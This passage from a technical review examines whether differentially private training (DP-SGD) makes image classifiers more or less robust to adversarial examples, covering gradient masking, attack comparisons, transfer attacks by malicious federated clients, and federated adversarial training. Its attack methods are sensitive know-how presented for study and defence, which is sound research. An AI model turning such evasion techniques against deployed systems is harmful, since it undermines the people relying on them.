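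*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) comes closest to using one source of noise for both privacy and robustness, although the privacy it offers is for training data. Its training procedure adds noise to the inputs and to a hidden layer, and a formula converts the amount of that noise into a PixelDP-style robustness bound. The predictor must still be randomised at prediction time, so adding noise only during training would not be enough.

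Jin and colleagues do the reverse and use a robustness certificate to protect the privacy of the input. If every input within a distance R of x gets the same label, someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted. In one test, an observer tried to infer a sensitive attribute from a prediction and the user's other attributes. Smoothing widened the median range of values consistent with the prediction from 23.50 to 29.96. In another test, an attack that reconstructs typical training faces succeeded 73% of the time without smoothing and 4% with it. At a weaker setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the model kept 98.4% accuracy, while DP-SGD reduced accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection.

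These results concern observers who see only the predicted label. The service itself still receives the original input. Smoothing also did not prevent model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model on the original's predictions. The attacker could use that copy as a surrogate, but changing a correctly certified prediction would still require a perturbation larger than the certified radius.

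## First experiments on privately trained models, and gradient masking

Private training does not guarantee resistance to altered inputs, but DP-SGD could still make models harder to fool as a side effect, because clipping and noise change what a network learns. Two early studies tested this on small networks, mostly with handwritten digits, and both found that private training often made the networks easier to fool. The second also showed that in some cases where private networks seemed harder to fool, the attacks had failed for technical reasons.

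### A private digit classifier

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compares the same network trained on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The network was a version of LeNet, an early design with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The private version was trained with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gave an ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 40 steps.

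| Attack | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.14% | 96.53% |
| PGD, r = 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| PGD, r = 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| PGD, r = 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The private network started 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network and was almost 20 points less accurate at r = 0.1. Its lower starting accuracy explains little of this gap, because it kept only 63% of that accuracy while the ordinary network kept 81%. The gap narrowed at larger limits because both networks had very little accuracy left.

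Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each test image was from the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the image. If the correct label has score f₁ and another label has score f₂, the estimated distance is

|f₁ − f₂| / ‖∇ₓf₁ − ∇ₓf₂‖.

Private training reduced the average Euclidean distance to the nearest wrong label by about 16%, from 1.965 to 1.654. The private network's loss also curved more sharply around the images, which earlier research had linked to weaker robustness. But linear estimates of distance are less reliable for networks that curve more.

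A further test didn't depend on gradients. On MNIST-C, a version of the digits with common corruptions such as blur and fog, the ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. With fog, the figures were 91.6% and 27.0%. The test shows that the private network handled changed inputs worse in general, but it isn't evidence about evasion, because no attacker chooses these corruptions.

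The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Private training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.3% to 70.1%, so Tursynbek and colleagues considered accuracy under attack uninformative and compared distances instead. The distances were about 11% shorter for the private network. However, the published averages can't all be right. For the ordinary network, the largest change to any one value averages 0.268, but it can never exceed the Euclidean distance, which averages 0.178.

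Some private networks nevertheless looked more robust. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping threshold C to 3 or more, accuracy under strong FGSM attacks levelled off as r grew, at a higher value for larger C. They suggested that the extra noise, which is proportional to C, had helped training find a more robust solution. The levelling off is itself a reason to doubt this explanation. An attacker with a large enough r can turn every digit into the same grey square, so accuracy under a working attack must eventually fall to the level of guessing.

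### How a model can mask its gradients

The Pelta shield described earlier hides a model's gradients on purpose, but gradient masking can also happen by accident. The linear classifier from earlier sections, for example, has score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. Multiplying its weights and bias by 1,000 leaves every predicted label the same but raises the score of the input (1, 1) from 0.5 to 500. If the scaled classifier has weight vector w and assigns probability p to the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss at this input is −(1 − p)w. The factor 1 − p is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM then has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged.

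The classifier still misclassifies the input (0.8, 1.2). An attacker can find this input by following the gradient of the score instead of the loss, or by dividing the score by 1,000 before computing the loss. The example also shows that large weights don't by themselves make a model fragile, since the distance to the boundary hasn't changed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences spoil gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong, for instance because of rounding errors. They may depend on randomness at prediction time, or they may become too small or too large to use. Seven of the nine defences the paper examined, all from one 2018 conference, relied on such effects. The paper's adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Those defences disrupted gradients by design, whereas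 DP-SGD would do so only as a side effect.

Researchers look for masking by comparing attacks. An attacker who knows the parameters can do anything that an attacker without them can do, so if the better-informed attacker does worse, the attack has probably failed to use its information. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, collected seven signs that a model's gradients are sound:

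1. Attacks with many steps do better than attacks with one.
2. White-box attacks do better than black-box attacks.
3. Attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't.
4. An attack with no perturbation limit always succeeds.
5. More steps make an attack more successful.
6. A larger r makes an attack more successful.
7. Direct attacks do better than attacks transferred from a similar surrogate.

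Gradient-free and transfer attacks are especially useful here because neither needs the target's gradients. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises treating the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) likewise warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that their own, longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

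*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) supports these warnings. One of its CIFAR-10 networks was trained with gradient clipping but no privacy noise. The network scored 93% on unaltered images, and at r = 8/255 it scored 54% under FGSM, 41% under a gradient-free attack and 11.5% under PGD. PGD was the strongest of the three, as expected when gradients are reliable, and it reduced accuracy to zero when the perturbation was unlimited. The network therefore passed several checks for gradient masking, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero at r = 8/255, so it had no robustness at that limit. Clipping alone may be enough to mask the gradients of a fairly large network.

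### Three attacks on two networks

Boenisch and colleagues tested whether gradient masking could explain why some settings looked robust. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, a LeNet variant and one of their own design, with several combinations of σ and C. Each attack started from 1,000 test images that the attacked network classified correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy didn't directly affect the comparison.

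The first attack was PGD. The second, by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed limit. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′),

where g measures how far the model still is from giving the wrong label, and a search sets the constant c. The third was the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original image, staying on the wrong side of the boundary. Boenisch and colleagues ran it for 25,000 steps.

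Under PGD, the ordinary LeNet was more robust than every private version. Results for the other network were mixed. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 3, the private version was about as robust as the ordinary one or more so. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and still failed on some images, similar to the levelling off that Tursynbek and colleagues had seen.

The networks trained at σ = 2 and σ = 3, which had seemed to resist PGD, were among the easiest to fool with the Boundary Attack. With changes of Euclidean length up to 1, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of images at σ = 2 and 93.6% at σ = 3, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network.

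The next table shows the effect of raising C while σ stays at 1.3. It gives the Boundary Attack's success rate at r = 1 and the perturbation the Carlini and Wagner attack needed to fool the model every time. This perturbation is probably an average over images, because the Boundary Attack still failed on 17% of images at r = 2 against the ordinary version of the second network.

| Training | LeNet, Boundary Attack | LeNet, perturbation needed | Second network, Boundary Attack | Second network, perturbation needed |
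|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 1.21 | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 38.5% | 1.06 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 41.3% | 1.03 | 26.6% | 1.17 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 49.7% | 0.93 | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| DP-SGD, C = 10 | 57.2% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.45 |

All four rows for private models have the same ε because they share the same σ, but the Boundary Attack's success rate on the second network ranges from 21.6% to 86.9% across them. An operator who knows only a model's ε can't tell how vulnerable it is to this attack.

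The noise in each update is proportional to C. With a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250, the noise added to each weight in one step has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 1.3 × C/250, or 0.00026 when C = 1. Over the 12,000 steps in fifty passes through the data, the noise would move a typical weight by about 0.03 at C = 1 and 0.28 at C = 10 if nothing pulled the weights back. A lower learning rate would reduce this drift without changing ε. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) later attributed the poor robustness of private models largely to such settings and not to privacy itself.

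Boenisch and colleagues then chose settings that would mask the second network's gradients while keeping its accuracy fairly high.

| Training of the second network | Boundary Attack, r = 1 | Perturbation needed, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 50 epochs | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| σ = 2, C = 5, 50 epochs | 95.3% | 1.34 |
| σ = 2, C = 6, 40 epochs | 80.7% | 1.64 |
| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs | 82.7% | 1.82 |

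PGD's success against these three models levelled off, even with more steps or a larger r. But the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the first of them on 95.3% of images. Its changes had a Euclidean length of at most 1, while a PGD attacker who may change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.3 can make a change of length up to 8.4. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, because a change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by more than 0.3, but the difference is still large.

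The last column shows that masking also distorted the results of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The attack needed larger changes to fool each of the three masked models than to fool the ordinary one, which would make them look more robust. It eventually fooled them every time, so they passed the fourth check, but some of the altered images for the third model were entirely black.

The models' internal gradients help explain these failures. At the first fully connected layer, they ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary networks and from −200 to 200 in private versions of the second network. In the three masked models, most gradients were exactly zero and the rest were extremely large. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that large gradients also make private models more vulnerable, citing work on transfer by Demontis and colleagues. But that work concerns gradients with respect to the input,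 and the rescaled linear classifier shows that a model can have much larger gradients without being any easier to fool.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) misreports the 95.3% result, stating that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference from 19% to 95%. Those figures are for the Boundary Attack, an evasion attack that reveals nothing about who was in the training data. The 95.3% result also comes from a model that the original researchers deliberately trained to mask its gradients, so it isn't typical of private training.

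### The exceptions with tight clipping

With C = 1, private training appeared to make the second network more robust. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed a perturbation of 1.37, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary version. Masking might have inflated this figure too, but the Boundary Attack results give some support for a real benefit. At r = 2, that attack succeeded on 70.9% of images with private training and 83.2% without. The difference was smaller for LeNet, at 75.7% with private training and 79.4% without. At r = 1, both private networks were easier to fool than the ordinary ones, one slightly and the other clearly, so any benefit was limited to larger perturbations.

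The benefit seems to come from clipping rather than noise. When Boenisch and colleagues clipped gradients at C = 1 and added no noise, attacking the second network required a perturbation of 1.41. Adding noise lowered this to 1.37 at σ = 1.3, 1.31 at σ = 2 and 1.24 at σ = 3. Noise also helped the Boundary Attack at r = 2, which succeeded on 65.2% of images without noise and 74.1% at σ = 3. Clipping provides no differential privacy without noise, but in this network the noise reduced the gain in robustness.

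These exceptions are too small and inconsistent to support a general rule. The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled LeNet with a smaller perturbation in every clipped or private setting than with ordinary training. The tables also give only one figure per setting and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the network.

### Transfer between ordinary and private models

Boenisch and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples crafted against one model fooled others. Examples transferred better from ordinary models to private ones than in the other direction. Examples crafted on private models with C = 1 or 3 transferred to other private models better than examples crafted on ordinary models did. Examples crafted on models with a large C transferred poorly, and those models were easily fooled by examples from other models. The same trends appeared with PGD and with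 the Carlini and Wagner attack, though PGD examples transferred much better. PGD gives the fairer comparison because it used the same perturbation size, r = 0.3, for every model, while the Carlini and Wagner attack usually stopped at smaller changes on private models.

These results matter for a federation that trains its global model under differential privacy and keeps it secret. The malicious clients described earlier can pool their data and train an ordinary surrogate, since they have no reason to protect a model that never leaves their own computer. This also avoids the loss of accuracy that private training causes, which would be severe with only a few clients' data. If the MNIST results carry over, the difference in training methods won't protect the global model, because adversarial examples transfer more easily from an ordinary model to a private one than the other way around.

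The attackers might do better still by training their surrogate like the target, with a small clipping threshold. This would fit Li, Gao and Wang's finding that a surrogate trained by federated learning matches a federated target better. It would be worth testing whether clipping alone is enough, because if it is, the attackers could copy the useful part of the target's training without adding noise.

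Private models may be easy targets for transferred examples because almost any large change causes them to make errors, which would be a simpler explanation for the asymmetry than shared weaknesses. A limit of 0.3 per pixel allows large changes to a digit, and Tursynbek and colleagues found that their private network performed badly even with fog. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking with random noise of the same size as a check, which would help separate the two explanations, though the difference matters little to an attacker.

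Boenisch and colleagues also trained every model centrally and used DP-SGD instead of user-level DP, so their experiments left out several features of a real federation. It is unknown whether user-level DP masks gradients in the same way. A developer can check with little effort by training an ordinary surrogate model, crafting adversarial examples on it, and testing them on the private model. If these examples succeed more often than a direct attack with the same r, the private model is less robust than the direct attack suggested.

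### Evidence from a larger model

Neither early study attacked a large network. In the closest follow-up, *Augment then Smooth* (2023), Wu, Ashari Ghomi, Boenisch and colleagues used randomised smoothing to measure certified accuracy, which gradient masking can't inflate. Their private models had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and for the other two datasets they trained a four-layer network from scratch. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of r = 0.25 with smoothing noise of 0.25, and accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

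| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.6% (99.14%) | 88.3% (98.13%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5% (89.28%) | 53.2% (85.87%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% (94.79%) | 3.3% (89.74%) |

The CIFAR-10 row, which covers a larger model, provides little evidence about the effect of privacy. Both networks had a certified accuracy below 10%, because neither had learned to cope with smoothing noise. A classifier that gave every noisy image the same label would score 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. With smoothing noise of 0.5, the two networks scored almost the same, at 9.7% and 9.8%.

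The MNIST row is more informative and goes against the early studies. The private network had higher certified accuracy, and the gap widened with smoothing noise of 0.5, where it reached 50.0% against 31.8% for the non-private one. Wu and colleagues conclude that private training doesn't always reduce certified robustness if the model has converged well.

Wu and colleagues also measured the input gradients of the MNIST models. Most images had smaller gradients in the private network than in the ordinary one, but a minority had very large ones. They suggest that clipping causes this by reducing the influence of rare and difficult examples, so the network never learns them properly. A private model can therefore look robust on average while some of its inputs remain very easy to attack.

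## Why later results on private training disagree

The early experiments suggested that private training makes models easier to fool. Cresswell still describes this as the usual outcome, arguing that clipping and noise slow training and leave less smooth decision boundaries. Bu and Zhang argue instead that private training need not reduce robustness, and that the clipping threshold C and the learning rate η matter more than ε. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* supports the opposite view with a mathematical analysis in which privacy noise can raise the loss under attack.

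The studies' conclusions conflict more than their measurements do. In most of the measurements, noise lowers robustness, while clipping may raise it, and the learning rate affects how much noise ends up in the model.

### Settings for accuracy and settings for robustness

Bu and Zhang ran their main experiment on SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They kept its layers fixed and trained a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. In one test they scaled every private gradient to the same length, which removes C as a separate setting, and varied the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under 20 steps of PGD at r = 2/255.

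| Learning rate | Private (ε = 2), unaltered | Private, attacked | Non-private, unaltered | Non-private, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 84.36% | 75.45% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.016 | 89.45% | 81.03% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.063 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 0.25 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 0.5 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 94.21% | 41.75% |

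All the private models have the same ε, but their robust accuracy ranges from 27% to 81%. Increasing the learning rate from 0.016 to 0.5 raised accuracy on unaltered images by three percentage points and lowered accuracy under attack by 54. This counts against the explanation that private models are fragile because they train slowly, since the models that trained more slowly here were mostly more robust.

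At its best setting, the private model beat the best non-private one by only 1.5 points, and it was almost five points less accurate on unaltered images. Its lead grew with the size of the attack. After a search for robust settings, the private model scored 68.9% at r = 4/255 and the non-private one scored 53.6%. At r = 8/255, the scores were 39.6% and 8.1%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Both C and η were tuned for the private models, but only η for the non-private ones. And in the learning-rate test the two groups never reached the same accuracy on unaltered images, so we don't know how robust a non-private model would be if its training stopped at 89% accuracy. However, Bu and Zhang plotted models at different stages of training and reported that no non-private model beat the private ones on both accuracy and robustness. That result covers only the models they trained.

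Most developers choose settings by ordinary accuracy. When Bu and Zhang did this with a simple search for each model, the private models scored 1.6%, 5.3% and 4.3% at r = 4/255 for ε of 2, 4 and 8, while the non-private model scored 12.0%. A developer who chose settings this way would therefore have ended up with a more fragile model with private training than without it.

Their general advice is to use a small C and a large learning rate, which needs some care. If C is smaller than nearly every gradient, then apart from the batch size each update is

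θ ← θ − ηC[Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + σz],

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Only the product ηC matters, and in the table a product of 0.016 gave the best robustness while 0.5 gave the worst. The paper's appendix also lists two settings for what appears to be the same robust model at ε = 2. One has η = 4 and C = 0.0625, a product of 0.25, and the other has η = 0.0625 and C = 0.25, a product of 0.016. The second fits the table much better, so anyone repeating the experiment should probably start there.

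### Whether the attacks could have missed something

Bu and Zhang used FGSM and a basic iterative version of it, as well as PGD and APGD, all of which follow the target's own gradients. They ran no black-box or transfer attack, so their tests would not detect masking that defeats every gradient method. The full AutoAttack would have been a better check because, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains, it includes the Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

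Masking still seems an unlikely explanation for the main CIFAR-10 result. The private and non-private models share fixed layers and differ only in a linear layer. Repeated attacks did slightly better than FGSM, and at r = 16/255 the private model's accuracy fell to 1.2%. The result under a Euclidean attack with r = 1 does look odd, because the private models tuned for accuracy all kept 9.0% to 9.7% accuracy, while the comparable non-private model kept 1.0%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the attack may have failed on one whole class.

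The results were worse when Bu and Zhang trained every layer. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, without searching carefully for robust settings. At r = 2/255 per pixel value, all versions, private or not, scored below 1.3%. With a Euclidean limit of 0.25, the private versions scored 47.0%, 56.9% and 57.4% for ε of 2, 4 and 8, against 66.9% without privacy. Bu and Zhang describe the private networks as almost as robust as the others, if not more so, but the Euclidean results don't support that. The ε = 2 network lost more than the non-private one, even relative to its lower starting accuracy. The best private version of a small vision transformer did better than the non-private one, scoring 10.4% against 0.1% at r = 2/255.

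### A theory with one trained number

Bu and Zhang also analyse a linear classifier. Their data form two equally common classes in d dimensions, one centred on (θ, …, θ) and the other on (−θ, …, −θ), where θ is here a number. The positive class is K times as spread out as the negative one. The classifier adds the coordinates and an intercept b, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Its weights are fixed at 1, and training adjusts only b.

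The most accurate intercept puts the boundary close to the compact negative class, which leaves room for the scattered positive class. An attacker gains most by pushing negative points across the boundary, because many of them lie just behind it. A lower intercept moves the boundary away from the negative points.

For example, in two dimensions with θ = 1 and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8, the most accurate intercept is about 1.09. With it, the classifier labels 99.8% of points correctly, but only 92.3% when an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.3. Lowering the intercept to 0.70 reduces accuracy on unaltered data by about 0.2 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack to 98.1%.

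Bu and Zhang prove that whenever private training produces an intercept below the most accurate one, the private classifier is the most robust possible linear classifier for some r. They also prove that when r is moderate and the private intercept lies between the most robust and most accurate values, any intercept with higher ordinary accuracy than the private one has lower robust accuracy.

The theorems do not show whether private training will produce such an intercept. Clipping makes it plausible because it reduces the influence of positive outliers, which move the boundary towards the negative class. When C is very small, every gradient has the same size. According to the paper, the two classes therefore balance at the robust intercept, but equally common classes would balance at every intercept, so this shows only that training could stop at a robust one. In a simulation, training stopped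 near the best intercept for r = 0.075, though with ε = 15, which is weak privacy.

Because the model has only one trained number, it also leaves out the main way noise could do harm, which is by building up in thousands of weights that an attacker could exploit.

### A theory with noise in every filter

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* includes the noise again. Each input in its data model consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch contains a common or rare version of a feature vector u that identifies the class, and the other contains Gaussian noise. The feature vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the noise.

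The network has m filters for each of two classes. Each filter computes its dot product with each of the two patches and sets negative results to zero, and the network averages the results for each class. DP-SGD trains the network for T steps with clipping threshold C, adding noise with standard deviation σₙ at each step. The analysis assumes that the features are much larger than the patch noise and that the patch noise is at least as large as σₙ. It also assumes that each batch is a fixed share of the data, the learning rate is small, and the loss on every example stays above some positive constant.

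Under these conditions, with high probability, the average loss under attack is at most

L̄ + O([TC/m + √(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀] · r·d^(1−1/p)).

Here p describes how the attack is limited: p = 2 for Euclidean length and p = ∞ for a limit on each value. The parts are as follows:

- L̄ bounds the loss without an attack. It contains the starting loss, which fades during training, an error that shrinks like 1/√n with n examples, and a privacy error proportional to σₙ/‖u‖.
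- TC/m reflects how far T clipped gradients can move the weights.
- √(Td)·σₙ/m is the contribution of the noise, which wanders over T steps in d directions.
- √d·σ₀ comes from the random starting weights, which have standard deviation σ₀.
- r·d^(1−1/p) converts the attacker's limit into a Euclidean length.

At a fixed ε, longer training requires more noise per step, with σₙ growing like √T. The noise term then grows in proportion to T.

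The bound is looser than it needs to be. For a Euclidean attack, its last factor is r√d, even though the attacker's change has length at most r. With d = 784, the extra √d makes the attack terms 28 times larger. The published theorem also omits the learning rate, which multiplies both TC/m and the noise term in the proof and was the setting that made the largest difference in Bu and Zhang's experiments.

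An upper bound on the loss can't show that noise does harm. If noise raises the bound from 2 to 5, the true loss might still fall from 1 to 0.8. The analysis also gives no corresponding result for ordinary training, where gradients have no limit C and the first attack term could be larger.

The paper proves a lower bound on the expected loss without an attack, and part of that bound grows with σₙ². An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the loss under attack must be at least as high. This is evidence that noise can make predictions worse, but not that it increases the additional damage from an attack. The theorem's statement omits the learning rate that appears in its proof, and the bound could be negligible if that rate is small.

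In the experiments on artificial data, loss under PGD rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. The experiments on real images used ε = 3, C = 0.1 and r = 4/255. The researchers padded MNIST images with background and shrank them back to their original size, which made the digits smaller. As the padding ratio rose from 0% to 75%, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on unaltered images and from 95% to 1% under attack. The researchers did not train a network without privacy for comparison, and smaller digits may be easier to attack under any training method.

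On MNIST, the two sides have nearly the same results at the same limit. The unpadded score is 95%, and Bu and Zhang measured 95.8% for ε = 2 and 96.3% for ε = 4. Their non-private network scored 97.9%.

### Separating clipping from noise

Bu and Zhang's tables contain a better test of the effect of noise than their main comparison. For each dataset below, they used the same C and learning rate at every ε, so the private models differed mainly in the amount of noise. They trained the non-private models without clipping and at one-tenth the learning rate. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

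| Dataset and limit | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained, r = 4/255 | 0.16% | 9.69% | 28.09% | 15.99% |
| MNIST, r = 16/255 | 77.67% | 80.28% | 85.82% | 82.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, r = 8/255 | 54.62% | 57.87% | 60.52% | 47.24% |

Robust accuracy rose in every row as the noise fell, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than one percentage point. Bu and Zhang conclude that ε has little effect on robustness. That is true of the models they tuned for robustness, which scored between 69% and 71% on CIFAR-10 for all three values of ε, but not of the models in these rows.

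At ε = 8 the private models beat the non-private ones on all three datasets, so something other than noise must have helped them. Clipping is the obvious candidate, and it also helped one small network in Boenisch and colleagues' tests. The different learning rates could also have contributed. In Gomes's study, AutoAttack completely broke the clipped network, which is a reason to test clipping with stronger attacks.

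The clipping method also matters. Wu and colleagues compared standard DP-SGD with a variant that gives hard examples more weight, both at ε = 3. With smoothing noise of 0.5, the variant raised certified accuracy at r = 0.25 from 50.0% to 55.9% on MNIST but lowered it from 29.8% to 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST. A smaller C is not always better, because a very low C distorts the average gradient (*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, 2026).

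### How robustness can move either way

Suppose a linear classifier receives an input with one strong feature of value 1, 100 weak features of value 0.05, and 1,000 empty features of value 0. Ordinary training gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.2, so the score is 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2. The absolute weights add up to 21, so an attacker who can change each value by less than 2/21, or about 0.095, cannot change the label.

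Suppose clipping holds the weights of the weak features to 0.05. This could happen if the classifier relies on them mainly for a few hard examples, because clipping shortens the large gradients those examples produce. The score falls to 1.25, but the sum of the weights falls to 6, so the safe limit more than doubles. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would have left the limit unchanged. Privacy noise then gives each empty feature a small positive or negative weight, which matters only under attack, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features.

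| Training | Score | Sum of absolute weights | Safe limit per value | Safe Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 21 | 0.095 | 0.89 |
| Clipping only | 1.25 | 6 | 0.208 | 1.12 |
| Clipping, noise weights of ±0.002 | 1.25 | 8 | 0.156 | 1.12 |
| Clipping, noise weights of ±0.01 | 1.25 | 16 | 0.078 | 1.08 |

The private classifier is more robust than the ordinary one when training adds a little noise. With five times as much noise, it is still more robust to changes limited by Euclidean length but less robust to changes limited per value. A lower learning rate would shrink the weights that come from noise at the same ε, but this helps only if the classifier still learns the strong feature before training ends.

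### Possible causes of the disagreement

| Difference between experiments | Evidence that it matters | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping or noise | In the fixed-setting tests, less noise meant more robustness | Clipping without noise, attacked with full AutoAttack |
| Learning rate | At ε = 2, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 27% to 81% | An equally thorough search for non-private models |
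| Pretraining | At r = 4/255, Bu and Zhang's pretrained model scored 69% with robust settings and 0.2% with accurate ones; the small private network in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* scored 3% | The same network with and without pretraining |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | The private and non-private ranges did not overlap in the learning-rate test | Non-private models stopped early at matching accuracy |
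| Perturbation limit and norm | On MNIST at ε = 2, the private model trailed by 64.0% to 66.6% at a Euclidean r of 1 and led by 39.9% to 36.3% at r = 2 | Several limits under both norms |
| Attack strength | On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 2, switching from PGD to APGD widened the private model's lead from 5 to 14 percentage points | Black-box and transfer attacks |

The learning rate and the noise are the best-supported explanations for the disagreement, because each has been tested with little else changed. The most useful new control would be to compare models with the same accuracy on unaltered inputs. Fine-tuning can change a model's robustness even without differential privacy, and *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked this change throughout training in 231 models. Tracking models trained with and without DP-SGD in the same way would allow comparisons at equal accuracy.

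### Large pretrained models

Many organisations would start from a large public model and fine-tune it privately. Bu and Zhang's best results come from the simplest form of this approach, in which the public layers never receive noise. These results may depend on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 containing similar photographs. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* tested a mismatch by pretraining on upright CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuning and testing on rotated ones. With a rotation of 67.5 degrees, the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 37%. These figures are for images without adversarial changes, so the effect on robustness is unknown. The mismatch could be larger in practice, for example between public photographs and hospital scans.

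No published experiments appear to test whether private fine-tuning changes a language model's resistance to adversarial prompts, which are inputs worded to make a model misbehave. Recent studies address privacy risks instead. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) tests how well private fine-tuning prevents leaks of training data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practical privacy risk at a given ε was higher when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data.

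The word "robustness" can mislead here. *DP-SelFT* (2026) discusses methods that make private training more robust to the privacy noise in the parameters, not to evasion attacks. It adds that researchers have tested these methods mainly on images, and that it is unclear whether the methods work for large language models.

A test on language models would need to compare the privately fine-tuned model with an ordinary fine-tuned copy as well as the original, and preferably also with a copy fine-tuned with clipping but no noise. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). A comparison with the original alone therefore could not separate the effect of private training from that of fine-tuning itself.

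Researchers could also study a language model trained entirely under differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents one with one billion parameters, released openly, so anyone can attack it with full knowledge of those parameters. A fair comparison would need a non-private model with the same design and training data.

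## Training federated models to be both private and robust

Private training alone is an unreliable defence against evasion, so a model that must be both private and robust also needs a defence designed for altered inputs. Adversarial training is the leading one, and unlike smoothing, it lets a phone make each prediction with a single run of the model. In federated learning, however, clients with little data and memory have to do this training, and it can expose the training records that differential privacy protects.

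### Adversarial training on the clients

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, took the first known steps towards combining adversarial training with federated learning. The server runs FedAvg as usual, and only the clients' local training changes:

1. The client receives the global model and takes a batch of N examples.
2. It runs PGD against its own current copy of the model to alter K of the examples, and keeps their correct labels.
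3. It adds up the gradients for the K altered examples and the N − K unaltered ones, and takes a step.
4. After its last batch, it returns its parameters for averaging.

The adversarial examples never leave the client. Zizzo and colleagues first tested this approach with 51 clients that held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. They made half of the images in each batch adversarial. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

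| Dataset | r | PGD steps | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 92.8% (99.2%) | 90.9% (99.1%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 80.4% (89.3%) | 69.4% (88.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 38.6% (75.2%) | 35.6% (70.3%) |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by two or three percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by eleven on Fashion-MNIST. The conditions were easy for federated training, and MNIST is also an easy dataset. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) write in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that its classes are balanced and easy to separate, so results on it can overstate how well a federated method generalises.

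### Few passes over uneven data

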